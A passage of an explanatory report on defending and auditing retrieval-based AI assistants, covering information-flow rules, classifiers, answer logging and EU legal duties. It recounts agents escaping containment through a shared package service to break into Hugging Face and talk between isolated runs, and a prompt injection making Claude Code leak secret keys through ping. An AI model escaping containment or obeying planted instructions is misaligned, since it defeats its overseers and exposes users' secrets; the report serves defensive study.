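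FlowSeal also withholds information it should share. In another test, the data's owner would consent if asked, so disclosure was the correct outcome. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences. With FlowSeal, the agent asked for consent less often, so many legitimate requests went unanswered.

In a small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that asks the agent to correct records extracted 34.7% of the items under another defence, PrivacyChecker, and none under FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word in what the agent wrote, so it could have missed a paraphrase or a revealing deletion. In the main simulations, FlowSeal added about 2 cents to the cost of each run and 37% to the running time.

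In FIDES, as Costa and colleagues describe it, software outside the language model checks each tool call. Shim and colleagues suggest that FIDES would fail against their attacks because the model itself enforces the policies, which doesn't match that design. They did not run FIDES, so its performance against these attacks remains untested.

### What a correct check can still miss

**Wrong labels.** To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. Their labels therefore matched the attacks exactly, which no company's labels will. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that someone may have shared the email more widely.

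Costa and colleagues guarantee explicit secrecy, which still allows leaks through the agent's choice of operations. Let *d* and *d′* be two versions of the company's data that differ only in what C says, and let *g* be the operations the agent carried out on *d*. Explicit secrecy requires *g(d)* and *g(d′)* to look the same to an outsider who can't read C. Non-interference, the stronger property, requires *g(d)* to look the same to that outsider as *g′(d′)*, where *g′* is the operations the agent would choose if it started again with *d′*, which may differ from *g*.

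The assistant that offers early payment only if the margin is above 10% satisfies explicit secrecy, because sending a fixed offer has the same visible effect whatever C contains. It violates non-interference, because it would have sent nothing if the margin had been 10% or lower, and the supplier could notice the difference. SPA would reject the plan because the email step takes on C's label. It would do so before reading C, so the refusal would reveal nothing about the margin.

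**Unguarded exits.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards turned off, broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, which they also used to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The paper concludes that the containment was incomplete, not that containment can't work. A flow rule has the same weakness if the software enforcing it checks emails but not some other service that can send data out.

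**False content.** Costa and colleagues suggest that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the text may come from an untrusted source. The assistant could then send the supplier the terms from D without breaking the rule. SPA can also require the text to be trusted, but that would not stop the assistant from using B, last year's contract, which is genuine but out of date.

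### Compared with trained resistance and classifiers

Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. This needs no labels, doesn't forbid any task in advance, and helps even when the result is an answer to the user instead of a tool call. Shim and colleagues cite the strongest recent figure, OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol has a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier.

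That ratio isn't enough to work out how many failures remain. In the earlier example of a hundred emails, each with a 1% chance of success, cutting each email's chance to a sixth would reduce the attacker's overall chance from 63% to about 15%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can send more emails or adapt them to the new model. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adapted attacks got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and past 12 other defences with similar ease.

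A classifier is a separate model that looks for attacks in what the agent reads or is about to do. A company can add one to an existing product without labelling its documents or rewriting its tools. In a related defence, the language model drops every tool it doesn't expect to need before it starts work. When Costa and colleagues tested this defence on AgentDojo, 20 attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. Such defences may be enough for tasks in which mistakes are easy to correct. But an attacker can search for wording that gets past both the agent and its classifier.

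Flow rules are most useful when a single successful attack would be serious, as with a payment or the release of C. If the labels are right and every exit has a check, rewording the attack doesn't help. Training a model to resist attacks can cover cases the rules allow, such as an instruction that distorts a summary. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a classifier could approve a document and relabel it as trusted, but a malicious document approved by mistake could then get past the rule.

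Products already combine several of these methods. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code has a model assess proposed actions, applies fixed permission rules, and can run commands in a restricted environment. The paper also describes an earlier attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before "ping", which tests the connection to another computer. Instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and put them in the computer name that ping had to look up, which sent the keys to the attacker's server. A confidentiality label on the keys would have stopped this only if the software had also checked labels before running ping.

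## What should be recorded about each answer?

Suppose the supplier complains in March that the payment terms in Ana's October message were wrong. By then somebody may have edited the contract, the index will contain different passages, and the host may have replaced the model. Asking the assistant again won't show what happened in October, so the company needs a record made at the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the record of an answer must include the user's prompt, the retrieved context, the prompt template (the fixed text into which the application inserts the prompt and context) and the model's configuration. For the search, the paper adds the retrieved passages, the documents they came from, their similarity scores and the access filter. It also lists the embedding model's version, because scores from different embedding models can't be compared.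 If an assistant sends messages, the record also needs each message's destination and the decision that allowed the message to go there.

### The record for Ana's message

Suppose the outsider had copied D to Ben and the supplier, and Ana's search found all four documents. The software left out B because A had replaced it, and C because the supplier is not allowed to read it. The model received passages from A and D and wrote "within 30 days". The company requires both flow rules to hold. D made the trusted-action rule fail, so the software asked Ana to approve the message, and she did.

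| Field | Entry | Exact or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ana's account, 8 October, 10:41 | Exact |
| Software | Versions of the model, prompt template and embedding model | Exact, but the company relies on the host for the model's version |
| Documents | A, version 3, and D, email of 7 October, each with its hash | Exact |
| Times | A holds from 1 January, indexed 2 January, source checked 8 October | Exact, but somebody entered the start date by hand |
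| Transformations | Text extracted and split, no summary or translation | Exact if every program reports its work |
| Permission check | Ana may read A, B, C and D | Exact |
| Found but left out | B (replaced by A), C (closed to the supplier) | Exact |
| Context | One clause from A and one paragraph from D, with scores and order | Exact |
| Influence on "30 days" | A 0.92, D −0.03 | Estimate |
| Policy decision | Permitted flow passed, trusted action failed because of D, Ana approved at 10:42 | Exact |
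| Destination | The supplier's address, accepted by its mail server at 10:43 | Exact for the address, unknown for who read it |

An exact entry can still be misleading. The record shows that Ana approved the message, but not whether she read it first. A's start date may also be wrong, even if the software copied it correctly.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates checks that fixed software can run from checks that need a model. For example, when an agent saves a note to its memory, software can check where the note came from, but a model has to judge how much authority the source has. Whether the note is true remains unknown unless someone has a test for it.

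The influence scores are leave-one-out scores, which compare the answer's probability with and without each passage. The model gives the contract's term, "30 days", a probability of 0.94 with both passages, 0.02 without A and 0.97 without D. D's score is negative because it made "30 days" slightly less likely. Another method could produce different scores. The company doesn't need to run the test until somebody complains, if it has kept the context and the same model is still available.

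### Writing the record before the message leaves

If the assistant sent the email first and wrote the record afterwards, a crash in between would leave an email with no record of why it was sent. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that holds back a consequential action until a log has safely stored the decision permitting it. The software that makes the decision may use only what is already in the log, so it has to log Ana's approval before acting on it. A crash can still leave a logged decision with no email sent, so the log needs a second entry confirming that the mail server accepted the message.

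Janus and *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) both link their log entries in a hash chain. AuditWeave is a software library built for reviewers who have to trace one conclusion to its evidence. Nakrani points out that existing monitoring tools mostly serve the engineers who run a system. AuditWeave records calculations on tables in the same log as document searches, so if the 11% in C came from a spreadsheet, a reviewer could follow it back through the memo to the sales figures.

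The records take up little space if they contain only identifiers, hashes, labels and pointers to the full text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses 512 bytes per entry as an illustration. At that size, a run with a thousand entries takes up about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day add about half a terabyte daily, not counting the stored text. Writing the entries adds little delay, but scanning content and running checks with a model add much more.

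Combining records from different products is harder. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, agent software has no common format for such records. PROV covers only part of what an agent does, as does OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard that can follow a request across several programs. If one company makes Ana's assistant and another makes its email tool, an investigator may have to match the two products' logs by time.

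### What the large providers record

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of four providers as of 22 May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. All four can return sources with an answer. Bedrock supplies the address of each source document, and Anthropic attaches source references to the generated text. OpenAI's web and file searches label their results with sources, and Google can cite a customer's own documents, Google Search or Google Maps.

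None of the four cryptographically binds these citations to the corpus. The model generates the citations, and they contain nothing that would reveal a later change to the cited document. A company that runs its own search can partly address this by storing a hash of each passage when it retrieves it. If the provider stores and searches the documents, the company depends on what the provider returns.

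Ansari rates retrieval logging as "currently deployable", by which he means only that the basic technology is in commercial use. He also assessed it against twelve combinations of attacker role and capability, six of which were relevant. He judged the protection partial against four of those six and inadequate against the other two.

Anthropic and Google sign their models' reasoning so that their systems can detect changes when an application sends it back in a later request. Google also signs its models' requests to use tools. These signatures work within the provider's own service and don't let an outside auditor verify where an answer came from. Certificates that link an answer to its exact input and model exist only in research, so Ana's company has to trust its host about which model wrote the message.

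The providers' logs would probably be gone by the time the supplier complained in March. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have it keep none. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Google can also write requests and responses to the customer's own database, though for other companies' models this works only with regional connections. A company that wants evidence for longer therefore has to keep its own log.

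Ansari examined services for developers, not finished assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. He also left out Microsoft's Azure version of OpenAI's models because it largely duplicates OpenAI's service. Providers change these features often, so a buyer should check the product's current documentation.

### The log as another copy of C

A log that stores the whole context stores a copy of C every time the assistant uses it. After 200 questions about margins, the log would contain 200 copies, perhaps readable by every administrator who maintains the system. Storing the text once and linking each log entry to it avoids the duplication, but the stored copy still needs C's restrictions. If an outside investigator is not on C's list of readers, somebody has to authorise the access and record that decision too.

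A log can also carry an attack. If D had contained hidden instructions, the context stored in the log would include them, and if an investigator used a model to summarise the log, the model might follow them.

Replacing text with its hash doesn't always hide it. Suppose an entry contains only the hash of "11%". There are just 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so anyone can hash them all and find the match in a fraction of a second. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* to the text before hashing it:

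*entryₙ contains SHA-256(r : text)*

The company stores *r* with the text, outside the log, which also helps with deletion. Removing a log entry would break the hash chain, but the company can delete the text and *r* and leave the entry in place. The chain still verifies, and nobody can test guesses about the deleted text against the remaining hash. However, the company can no longer prove that someone else's copy is the text the model received.

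Deleting a stored text is not enough if the assistant has also summarised it or saved a note about it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that 153 of 435 works deal with provenance. Deletion requires a record of which items derive from which others, but the survey finds that most of these works keep only plain logs. A record of derivations would show the company where the summaries and notes are.

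### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about identifiable people. This includes the names and addresses in the emails, and the record of what Ana asked and when. The company margins in C are confidential but not personal, so the GDPR gives nobody a right to have them deleted.

Under Article 15, people can ask whether a company is processing their data and obtain a copy. Under Article 17, they can have the data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that the company needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law. Ana's company could therefore keep the record of the October message while it disputes the terms with the supplier. The legal-claim exception would not justify keeping every employee's questions forever in case one became useful.

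The EU's AI Act also requires logs, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants, but probably not those that send payment terms to a supplier. The main rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain, so it doesn't explicitly require a record of retrieved passages.

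Article 19 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the systems. The AI Act therefore defers to data protection law, but the GDPR's right to erasure makes an exception for records that another law requires. A company has to work out which provision prevails for each kind of data, and will have to do so less often if its logs contain few personal details.

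None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026 that amends the AI Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product

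Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

It is also uncertain how much detail will satisfy Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor human oversight. Ana's approval is an example of what such a log can miss. The paper's argument is an interpretation of the law, and the wording of Article 12 does not settle whether it is correct.

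### What authorities and security bodies advise

The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, has published guidance on RAG, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The guidance is not law, but these authorities enforce the GDPR in Germany, so a company there would need a good reason to ignore it.

According to the DSK, recording the sources makes the model's input traceable, but it doesn't show how the model turned that input into an answer. The DSK also says that people's GDPR rights cover personal data in the prompt, the output, the source documents and the index, and that a company can usually meet requests to see, correct or delete the data there. It doesn't discuss logs separately, but a log of prompts and outputs contains two of those four items.

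Security advice tends to favour keeping more records. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, recommends detailed, unchangeable logs of retrieval in the 2025 edition of its list of risks for language-model applications. Like OWASP's list, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and doesn't prescribe a record for each answer.

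The law firm Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) instead lists minimising logs as a way to protect privacy. A company can follow much of both recommendations by keeping the chained entries for a long time and deleting the text they point to sooner. If it deletes the text after 90 days, the entries will still show in March that the model received version 3 of A, but nobody will be able to rerun the model on the exact context to measure what D contributed.
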